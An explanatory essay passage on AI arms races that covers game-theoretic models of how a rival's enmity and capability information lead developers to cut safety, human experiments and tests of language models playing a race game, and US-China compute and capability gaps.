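# Racing to build decisive AI when rivals disagree about who should benefit

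## What are the rivals racing for, and what do they disagree about?

Several companies, most of them American, and the governments of the United States and China are competing to lead the development of artificial intelligence. Some of the people who direct this work, and many who advise governments on it, expect that a sufficiently advanced system would give its owner a lasting advantage over everyone who lacked one. The prospect of that advantage gives each side a reason to hurry, which tends to reduce safety. The rivals also disagree about how much each should benefit, by what rule, and on whose authority. Researchers study the contest with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

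### The terms

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology or power large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as a level of advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination", and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use his wording in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also requires that the holder be able to keep the position indefinitely. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang distinguish a "strategic monopoly" on power, which would leave rivals subject to one state's will, from new weapons that would give a state sweeping advantages but leave its rivals' nuclear deterrents intact. The monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage, but the weapons alone would not.

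*Decisive AI* is an AI system that would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage. The forum essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races* calls this "DSA-AI".

Suppose a village's wells are running dry and only deep drilling will reach water. The first household to strike water will own the only supply, and its neighbours will have to accept its terms, however rich or numerous they are. The deep well stands for decisive AI, and owning the only supply stands for the decisive strategic advantage.

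The villagers are in a *race* because each gains by finishing first and can go faster by accepting more risk. A household that doesn't line its borehole will reach water sooner but may foul the groundwater for everyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing more narrowly. For them, an actor races only if it makes its decisions about advanced AI primarily to get there before the others. Such an actor avoids any rule that might slow it down and tries to slow its competitors. A company that builds quickly because customers are waiting would not be racing under this definition.

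The *winner's advantage* is how much a side prefers its own safe victory to a rival's. On a scale where disaster is 0 and the side's own safe victory is 1, it equals 1 minus the value the side places on the rival's safe victory. Suppose a woman is racing the owner of the next plot to drill for water. If the owner is her sister, who would share the water freely, she might rate her sister's success at 0.95. The winner's advantage is then 0.05, and drilling recklessly to win would be foolish. If the owner is a man who has sworn to sell her nothing, she might rate his success at 0.1, which makes the winner's advantage 0.9. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who built a well-known model of an AI race around this quantity, call it enmity.

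A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. For example, when everyone at a concert is standing, nobody gains by sitting down alone, though all might be happier seated. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the case for racing as this kind of game between two powers, A and B. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
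|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and B can reason in the same way. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to race, which gives them 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends only on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. That order depends on how the winner would treat the loser, since that is what makes losing so bad.

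### Three disagreements about the gains

People who argue about how a winner should treat a loser are often arguing about different things.

Sometimes the rivals dispute only the size of the shares. Two villagers may accept that water has a price, but one wants to pay less than the other asks. Neither thinks the other's demand is unjust, and a price in between would settle the dispute.

Rivals can disagree about principle even if neither is greedy, and such a dispute is harder to settle. Among households sharing a well, one may want equal water for every house, a neighbour with nine children may want equal water for every person, and the household that paid for the drill may want water in proportion to money spent. Rules like these give very different answers for the United States and China. If the two countries split 100 units between them, equality between states gives each 50. Equality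 between persons gives China about 80, because it has some 1.4 billion people and the United States has about 340 million. A rule that rewards investment in computing gives the United States about 88, based on figures from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

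Rivals may also disagree about who has the right to decide. A villager offered plentiful free water may still object to a neighbour keeping the key to the pump. Much of the American argument for racing is about who decides. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies being first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as the best humans at every kind of mental work. They say they fear authoritarian power, and a more generous Chinese offer of money would not reduce that fear. Foreign governments have a similar reason to fear an American monopoly, even if its owners believe they are benevolent.

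None of this requires the rivals to be selfish. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate the claim that racing serves a nation's own interest from the claim that a nation ought to race because its victory would be much better for the world. Someone who sincerely holds the second, moral claim will still rate a rival's victory very low, so an altruist's winner's advantage can be as large as a selfish person's.

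Disagreement about the gains can affect the race in three ways.

Disagreement about who should benefit can raise the winner's advantage. In a simple case, each side values an outcome by the share of the gains it receives. A side that expects 40% of the gains if its rival wins then has a winner's advantage of 0.6. If it expects only 5%, its advantage is 0.95, and it has more reason to take risks to win.

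Disagreement over who should benefit can block a deal on shares. If Washington holds out for 88 units and Beijing for 80, together they claim 168 units when only 100 are available. Talks then fail even if both governments would prefer a 60–40 split to the dangers of racing.

Disagreement about who should benefit can also weaken promises to share. A winner that never accepted the loser's claim will have the power and a motive to break its word. If a side is promised a 40% share but sees only a one-in-four chance of receiving it, and expects nothing otherwise, it should treat the promise as worth 10%.

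Disagreement over who should benefit and distrust of the winner need different remedies. A fairer formula won't help if one side doubts that the winner will honour it, and the sides must agree on what to promise before an unbreakable promise can help.

### The racers at the end of 2026

The front-runners are American companies, and they are close together. Epoch AI combines many test results into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top spot, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon not far below at 166. Less than three weeks later, on 9 November, Anthropic took the lead by releasing Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 against the previous high of 169. Even a gap of a few points is meaningful. Epoch gives a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than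 the older Claude Fable 5.1, which had tied with Gemini at 166.

How far China trails the United States in AI depends on the measure. In model quality, the gap is a few months. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the leading American laboratories six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could reach nine months under tighter American restrictions. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gives a figure more favorable to China, a performance difference of around 3%, the smallest on record. The figures can all be right, because a model that scores 3% lower may match what American laboratories had six months earlier.

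China is much further behind in computing capacity. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the power supply, and from that the number of chips, at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest in the country. The estimate is the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, the SpaceX data center in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity. Even at the top of the range, the Huawei site would have roughly an eighth of the capacity of Colossus 2, and Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. The gap is caused by the supply of chips. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.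 Somala and Bye think American export controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that this second yardstick matters more. Parrack puts the American advantage in computing at nine to one (Wang says roughly seven to one) and expects it to become more important as AI improves. A country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, and can use more AI workers in its economy or, if needed, its armed forces. On this view, the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its real advantage.

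Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its computing capacity while the United States could not. America can then have a large national lead without any American company being far ahead of its rivals. If the United States had nine times China's capacity, split equally among four companies, each would have only a little more than twice the capacity of a single pooled Chinese project.

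### Is there a decisive prize?

In an essay reported in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, Verity Harding argues that AI has no "finish line", no point after which one nation can be said to have won. Harding directs the AI & Geopolitics Project at Cambridge University and once led policy at DeepMind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree. They write that a race needs a goal, which is why there is no such thing as a GDP race, but that a decisive strategic advantage would be a goal, and they see no other clear candidate. If they are right, whether AI has a finish line depends on whether a lead in AI could ever become decisive.

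They doubt that a decisive advantage would come easily. Dominance may depend on the size of the lead. An AI at capability level 30, for example, might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Advocates of racing seem instead to picture a threshold that lets the first side across it dominate anyone still below. Rivals can also stay close by training their own systems on the answers of the leader's models, a technique called distillation, or by stealing the models. In 2025, AI companies were at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means protection against the best-resourced state attackers. A government that saw itself falling hopelessly behind could also turn to sabotage or missile strikes on data centers.

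Those who expect a decisive advantage reply that a lead in time can turn into a much larger lead in capability. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI systems begin to improve AI in a rapid feedback loop, an *intelligence explosion* (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). In an invented example, dominance takes a gap of 15 levels of capability. If both sides advance one level a month, a nine-month lead gives a gap of only 9 levels, which is too few. But if the leader's AI takes over the research and progress jumps to ten levels a month, the leader gains 90 levels in the nine months before its rival reaches the same turning point. So whether the American lead that Wang reports is modest or overwhelming depends on how fast AI can speed up its own development.

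Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a decisive advantage requires somebody to control the AI, and that such fast progress makes loss of control more likely. This is a good reason to value the prize less, but it does not show that nobody could win it.

Nuclear weapons are a separate obstacle. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that superhuman AI would be decisive only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, and that even superhuman AI would struggle to overcome them. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and targeting to transform missile defence, leaving older militaries "hopelessly outclassed". In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) do not claim to know who is right,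 but they object when Fearon discounts superintelligence as something nobody can yet conceive of, because a threat that is hard to imagine may still be likely.

Another doubt is about how fast societies can use what AI makes possible. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative. But they argue that the pace of transformation will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They are also cautious about the feedback loop that Aschenbrenner relies on. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. The three researchers plan to repeat the tests with better models. They see a growing gap between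 AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. Two of them had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

The strongest reply is that these delays affect some uses of AI more than others. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list the possibility of a cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure, which would need no clinical trial and no cooperation from its victims. Conquest by drone, however, would require factories, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. The argument about institutional delays is therefore more persuasive about economic dominance than about a sudden attack, and the case for a decisive advantage depends on a sudden attack being enough.

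Some scholars think that talk of an AI race helps create one. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) describes this rhetoric spreading when companies were already competing for scarce researchers and China was announcing ambitions to lead. The paper lists an incentive to cut corners among the risks of both the rhetoric and a real race. Since then, Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American technology companies have also promoted the idea of a race in newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional hearings.

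The evidence that China is racing is weaker. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. In Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), Edemilson Paraná describes a loop in which American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and Chinese advances then seem to justify more restrictions. Beijing Review is a state magazine with an interest in that message, but Rendall and colleagues, who have no such interest, also warn that talk of a race could push China into racing.

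Keeping quiet about decisive AI does not change whether it is possible. The argument about rhetoric is about what the rivals believe, and their belief that decisive AI is possible is enough to start a race, even if they are wrong.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adjust the payoffs given earlier to reflect their doubts. They cut the reward for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage is uncertain, and the reward when both race from 2 to 1 because a race is dangerous. Restraint by both sides is now a Nash equilibrium, since a side that breaks away still gets 3. Racing by both is an equilibrium too, since a side that stops alone falls from 1 to 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, the one that is best whatever the rival does. But racing still never yields less than holding back, and it yields more if the rival races, so on these numbers a government with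 any doubt about its rival would race. The case for restraint therefore depends on their further claim that racing convinces the rival it must race too, while holding back makes the rival less likely to start.

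## How does the value of winning lead developers to cut safety?

The payoff tables above gave each side only two choices, to race or to hold back. A real developer decides how much safety work to give up for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this decision. In the model, the amount of safety work a developer gives up depends on the winner's advantage.

### The rules of the race

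In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then picks a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and chooses a safety level of 0.9, while team B has a capability of 0.5 and chooses a safety level of 0.3. Subtracting safety from capability gives A a score of −0.1 and B a score of 0.2, so the less capable team wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so B's victory carries a 70% chance of disaster.

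As before, a disaster is worth 0 to a team and its own safe victory is worth 1. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity, or winner's advantage, so at *e* = 1 a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by 1. If μ is 5, the strongest possible team starts 5 points ahead of the weakest, and risk-taking seldom changes the result. If μ is 0.2, risk-taking decides nearly every race, and as μ approaches 0 the only equilibrium is for all teams to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little to change μ because it depends mostly on the technology, but they suggest favouring research approaches in which risk-taking gains little.

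### How much safety each team gives up

The simplest case is a race in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. This can happen because an organisation may know exactly what resources it has without knowing how hard AI is to build or which approach will work. Because the teams are equally ignorant, they all choose the same safety level, and each of the *n* teams has a 1 in *n* chance of winning.

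Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each time it wins a race that a rival would have won, it swaps an outcome worth *s*(1 − *e*) for one worth *s*, a gain of *se*. Its expected gain is therefore

ε × *se*/μ.

The cost comes in the races it would have won anyway, which are 1 in *n*. Those victories are now riskier by ε, so the expected loss is

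ε × 1/*n*.

If the gain were larger than the loss, every team would cut further, and if it were smaller, every team would add precautions. The equilibrium is where they are equal:

*s* = μ/(*en*), when μ is less than *en*, and *s* = 1 otherwise.

With two teams and μ = 1, an enmity of 1 gives a safety level of 0.5, and so a 50% chance of disaster. Lowering enmity to 0.5 raises the safety level to 1 and reduces that chance to zero.

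Adding teams raises the risk. At an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 0 with two teams, 33% with three and 60% with five. A team in a crowded race is unlikely to win by playing safe, so it has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed.

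The calculation changes if each team knows its own capability and nothing else. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it has more to lose from an unsafe victory and takes more care. In equilibrium a team with capability *x* chooses

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. For two teams this is *x*/(1 + *e*). The more capable team always wins, and when μ = 1 the better of two random draws averages 2/3. At an enmity of 1 the winner's average safety is therefore 2/3 divided by 2, or a third, which makes the risk of disaster 67%. At an enmity of 0.5 it is 2/3 divided by 1.5, and the risk is 56%.

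If everyone knows every capability, all that matters is the gap between the top two teams, Δ. Suppose the leader's safety level is *s*. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. These are equal when

*s* = Δ/*e*,

and if the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would overtake it. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up would have to drop to 0.2 to win, and a 20% chance of an outcome worth 1 is no better than a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5.

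With two teams and μ = 1, the gap between them averages one third. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level equals the gap, so the average risk is 67%. At an enmity of 0.5, its safety level is twice the gap for gaps up to 0.5, and safety is complete for larger gaps, so the average risk falls to 42%.

The table gives the probability of disaster for two teams with μ = 1.

| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
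|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.95 | 47% | 66% | 65% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

These numbers are not forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or *e* for the real race and the model assumes an exact one-for-one trade between safety and speed for simplicity. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the numbers, because teams will accept more danger to win if they think losing would be worse.

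### How a quarrel over shares raises enmity

The two middle rows of the table match the cases in the previous section, where a side expected either 40% of the gains if its rival won (an enmity of 0.6) or only 5% (0.95). If a quarrel over shares lowered both sides' expectations from 40% to 5%, the risk of disaster would rise from 17% to 47% in a race where neither side knows any capability, even its own, and from 58% to 66% where each side knows only its own.

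The second of these increases is much smaller, and it probably describes real races better, since states and companies know more about themselves than about their rivals. On these numbers, settling the disagreement would still leave a race that is more likely than not to end in disaster. Settling it helps more when ability counts for more. If μ is 2, the same change in expectations raises the risk from 21% to 32%, so settling the disagreement would remove about a third of the risk.

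Disagreements about principle, or about who decides, enter the formula in the same way. A government that objects to living under its rival's decisions may value the rival's victory at only 0.05, even if the rival offers it 40% of the profits. It will then behave like a government that expects only 5% of the profits.

Enmity can be high even when rivals agree about who should benefit. Two teams that both accept that the winner should take everything also have an enmity of 1. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives two reasons why states might have high enmity. One is that they are already rivals. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if it had been racing Britain instead of Germany. The other is the size of the prize. Even bitter rivals are unlikely to take many risks to build the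 next fighter jet first, because they lose little by coming second. Expecting AI to be decisive can therefore cause high enmity, as can a dispute over shares.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) has a similar-looking but simpler formula, in which each country's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". Its conclusion is that countries cut alignment work (making AI do what people intend) to the lowest workable level. They would do so even if the coefficient were zero, because a country's own safety work doesn't affect its rival's capability in the formula. The result comes from leaving out disaster. Armstrong and colleagues include disaster, which is why their teams usually keep some precautions and why the amount depends on enmity.

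### Is it safer to know how the others are doing?

At every level of enmity in the table, the race is safest when the teams know nothing about their capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a case where true information does harm. A team that doesn't know how capable it is can't tell whether it needs to cut corners. Once teams find out, the weak ones know that they can win only by taking risks.

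In their abstract, the three researchers go further and write that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities. Their formulas support this only in some cases. With μ = 1 and an enmity below 1, a race in which all capabilities are public is safer than one in which each team knows only its own. The order reverses when capability matters more. With μ = 2 and an enmity of 1, the risk is 0 with no information, 33% when each team knows its own capability and 42% when all capabilities are public.

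The reversal has to do with which teams take risks. When capabilities are private, only weak teams are reckless, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as μ grows. When capabilities are public, even two strong teams will cut corners if they are close in capability, and a close race is more likely than one in which every team is weak.

Privacy also changes the effect of adding teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

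Emery-Xu and colleagues question the 2013 model's assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Research is less predictable than that, and a team that is slightly behind may get lucky. In their model, a lead raises the *probability* of winning by an amount that depends on *m*, the decisiveness of the race. A team that leads by 0.1 wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6, and 99% when *m* is 50. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

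Less decisive races are generally safer, since cutting corners improves a developer's odds of winning by less. Public information also looks better in such races. In an example with two states, an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness, *m*, is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Even then, public knowledge may add little danger. If the race in this example is infinitely decisive, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are public or private.

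Learning each other's capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, because the laggard is unlikely to catch up. Those who learn that they are close compete harder. In a very decisive race, close rivals will sacrifice almost all their safety for a tiny lead, so the added danger when rivals are close can outweigh the added safety when they are far apart. If luck matters more, a tiny lead is worth little, and the added safety is greater. The race is still at least as safe when developers know no one's capabilities, including their own, as when each knows only its own.

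Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear by boasting about missile production. The United States built missiles quickly rather than giving up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable public information might have prevented much of that build-up, but in the satellite race it had the opposite effect. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States, which had not been hurrying, launched its own satellite within four months.

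These cases illustrate the model but are weak tests of it. The danger of the missile build-up came mainly from the missiles themselves, rather than from any precautions engineers skipped while developing them. We also can't tell from the historical record how decisive either race was.

The model's implications for AI depend on which rivals are racing. The leading American companies are closely matched and their test scores are public, which is the most dangerous combination if a small lead decides the race. The gap in computing capacity between the United States and China is also public, but it is wide, which in this model should discourage the country that is behind.

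A very hostile laggard may not be discouraged by a wide gap, though. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models how states use risky technologies. In its model, a laggard facing a moderately adversarial competitor deploys the technology only if it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that related work by Stafford and co-authors found that a wide gap reduces risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. If that is right, disagreement over who should benefit would determine whether a large lead made the race safer or more dangerous. A large American lead, for example, would make the race safer only if China did not regard an American victory as a calamity.

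Uncertainty about who is ahead might also help rivals to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence between two players and conjectures that such uncertainty would make a moratorium stable in more circumstances. The model has no variable for this uncertainty, so it does not test the conjecture.

### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity. Real rivals may differ, because one may expect generous treatment from the other without offering it in return. The argument for the case where all capabilities are public can be extended to unequal enmities. The leader has to keep the runner-up from overtaking, so the runner-up's enmity limits how careful the leader can be. With a gap of 0.3, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.5 if the runner-up's enmity is 0.6, but only 0.32 if it is 0.95. The leader's own enmity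 makes no difference. A leader that wants to be more careful therefore has a selfish reason to care what the runner-up expects to receive if the leader wins.

The model also excludes teams with an enmity above 1, which would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Such a team would not hold back for fear of a shared catastrophe.

The teams choose their safety levels once. Armstrong and colleagues imagine the teams reaching this choice gradually, each trimming its precautions a little in response to the others, but calculate only the final levels. If the teams chose repeatedly, a team could reward a careful rival by staying careful, or punish a reckless one.

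The teams in the model also can't bargain, so they can't promise to share the gains, agree on a minimum level of safety or merge. The three researchers nevertheless recommend such steps, including building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and forming joint projects, which they sum up as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." Later work adds a windfall clause to the model, so that enmity depends on what the winner has promised.

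No payoff is below zero, so no team can regret entering the race. But firms can regret it in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where they race to reach AGI once the market exceeds a critical size, even though reaching it has a negative expected value.

Finally, only the winner's precautions matter in the 2013 model. A losing team's system might also do harm, so Emery-Xu and colleagues let overall safety depend partly on the loser's precautions. Each team then has less reason to be careful, because its rival gets some of the benefit. In the simplest case (two teams, μ = 1, no information and a perfectly decisive race), giving both teams' precautions equal weight raises the risk from 50% to 75% at an enmity of 1, and from 0% to 25% at an enmity of 0.5. If losers can cause disasters too, the risks in the table are probably too low.

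### People in a race for a hundred points

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han (2026) paid people to play a race of this kind. Each participant played a company competing against one other. In every round, both companies chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a company forward 1 step, while Unsafe development moved it forward 1.5.

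Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in each round. Two players who both chose Safe earned 1 point each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average game lasted nine rounds. The player further ahead at the end received a 100-point prize, worth £2, and tied players received 50 points each.

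The winner then risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The probability of that loss was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60% maximum had a 30% chance of losing their earnings. Tied players faced the same kind of risk, and players who lost the race faced none.

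Suppose two players each stick to one choice for all nine rounds. If both choose Safe, they tie and earn 59 points each. If one switches to Unsafe, that player wins and earns 121.6 points, unless a setback wipes them out. Allowing for setbacks, the switching player averages about 109 points when the maximum risk is 10%, 49 at 60%, and 12 at 90%. Mutual safety is therefore stable at the two higher risk levels but unstable at the lowest.

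If both players always choose Unsafe, each can expect to earn 61, 27 or 7 points, depending on the risk level. A player who switches to Safe alone loses the race and earns 5.4 points. For players who never vary their choices, both choosing Unsafe is therefore stable at all three risk levels. At the higher risk levels, each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as in the table that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adjusted for their doubts.

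The main analysis covers 338 people and their decisions from the second round on. They chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the data did not support it. They later added the 10% group, whose members took significantly more risks. This pattern fits the arithmetic, since mutual safety becomes stable between 10% and 60% and remains so at 90%. But people at the higher levels still chose Unsafe more than half the time, which left them much worse off.

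A separate test of players' willingness to gamble did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. The rival's last move was a better predictor. In one version of the analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had chosen it. Fernández Domingos and Han also report that players took more risks when they were behind.

The evidence for these two findings is weaker than the title suggests. Both come from analyses the researchers devised after their original predictions failed. Players who were behind took more risks mainly when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, and that result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates instead have leaders taking more risks. The link between risk-taking and the rival's last move is more robust, but it shrank by more than half and narrowly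 missed significance in an analysis that allowed for some pairs being consistently more reckless than others.

Because only winners bear the risk, the effect of falling behind is also hard to interpret. A player who expects to lose can choose Unsafe without expecting to bear its risk, and earns 1.4 points more per round by doing so. Laggards may have chosen Unsafe to collect those points, to catch up, or both. In a real AI race, a laggard's own accident could harm it. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the loser also suffers if the winner causes a disaster, which gives it a reason to want a careful race. Laggards in this experiment had neither reason for caution, so if anything they had a stronger incentive to choose Unsafe than laggards in a real race would.

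A more basic limit, for the question of who should benefit, is that the experiment varied the consequences of recklessness but kept the prize for winning at 100 points in every race. To test the effect of enmity, researchers could promise the loser 5 points in some races and 40 in others, and see whether participants took more care when the loser got 40.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 another team, which included both Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the game. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), copies of the same model raced each other. All seven models were older than the leading models of late 2026, and several were small, cheap versions.

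In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano (17%), Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and Claude Opus 5 (33%) chose it less often. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The table shows how often people and five of the models chose Unsafe at each level of maximum risk, rounded to the nearest percentage point.

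| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models took fewer risks as the penalty grew, while GPT-5-nano was cautious at every risk level, even at 10%, where caution is a mistake. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the arithmetic above, choosing Unsafe almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk. Its overall rate of 33% matches that of a player who always chooses Unsafe at 10% and never at 60% or 90%. Racing against a copy of itself may have helped, since its rival was inclined to reason the same way.

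Averages can hide large differences in behaviour. Pham and colleagues sorted all players' opening moves into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it barely helped predict GPT-5-nano's moves.

Armstrong and colleagues predict that extra teams usually add danger. In the races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players, but this is weak evidence against the prediction, because the points available in each round also changed with the number of players and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size.

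It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to a different, fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly recalled the rules 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may well understand the game better, but their choices alone don't prove it.

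The models also made very different choices depending on how their instructions described the company executive's willingness to gamble. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to gamble had almost no connection with how they played. If companies or governments let AI systems advise them on a race, the advice may therefore depend heavily on how they describe their own attitude to risk.

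## How much of the companies' speed comes from the contest for the prize?

A company with no rivals would still have reasons to hurry. Profits are worth more the sooner they come, and much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. Sharing the gains can weaken only the contest between companies, so the value of sharing depends on how much of their speed the contest causes. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the contest from the other two reasons.

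### A race with a calendar

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends a fixed 5% of its computing capacity on safety research. It chooses a share for research that makes its AI more capable, keeps that share fixed throughout the period, and uses the rest to serve customers.

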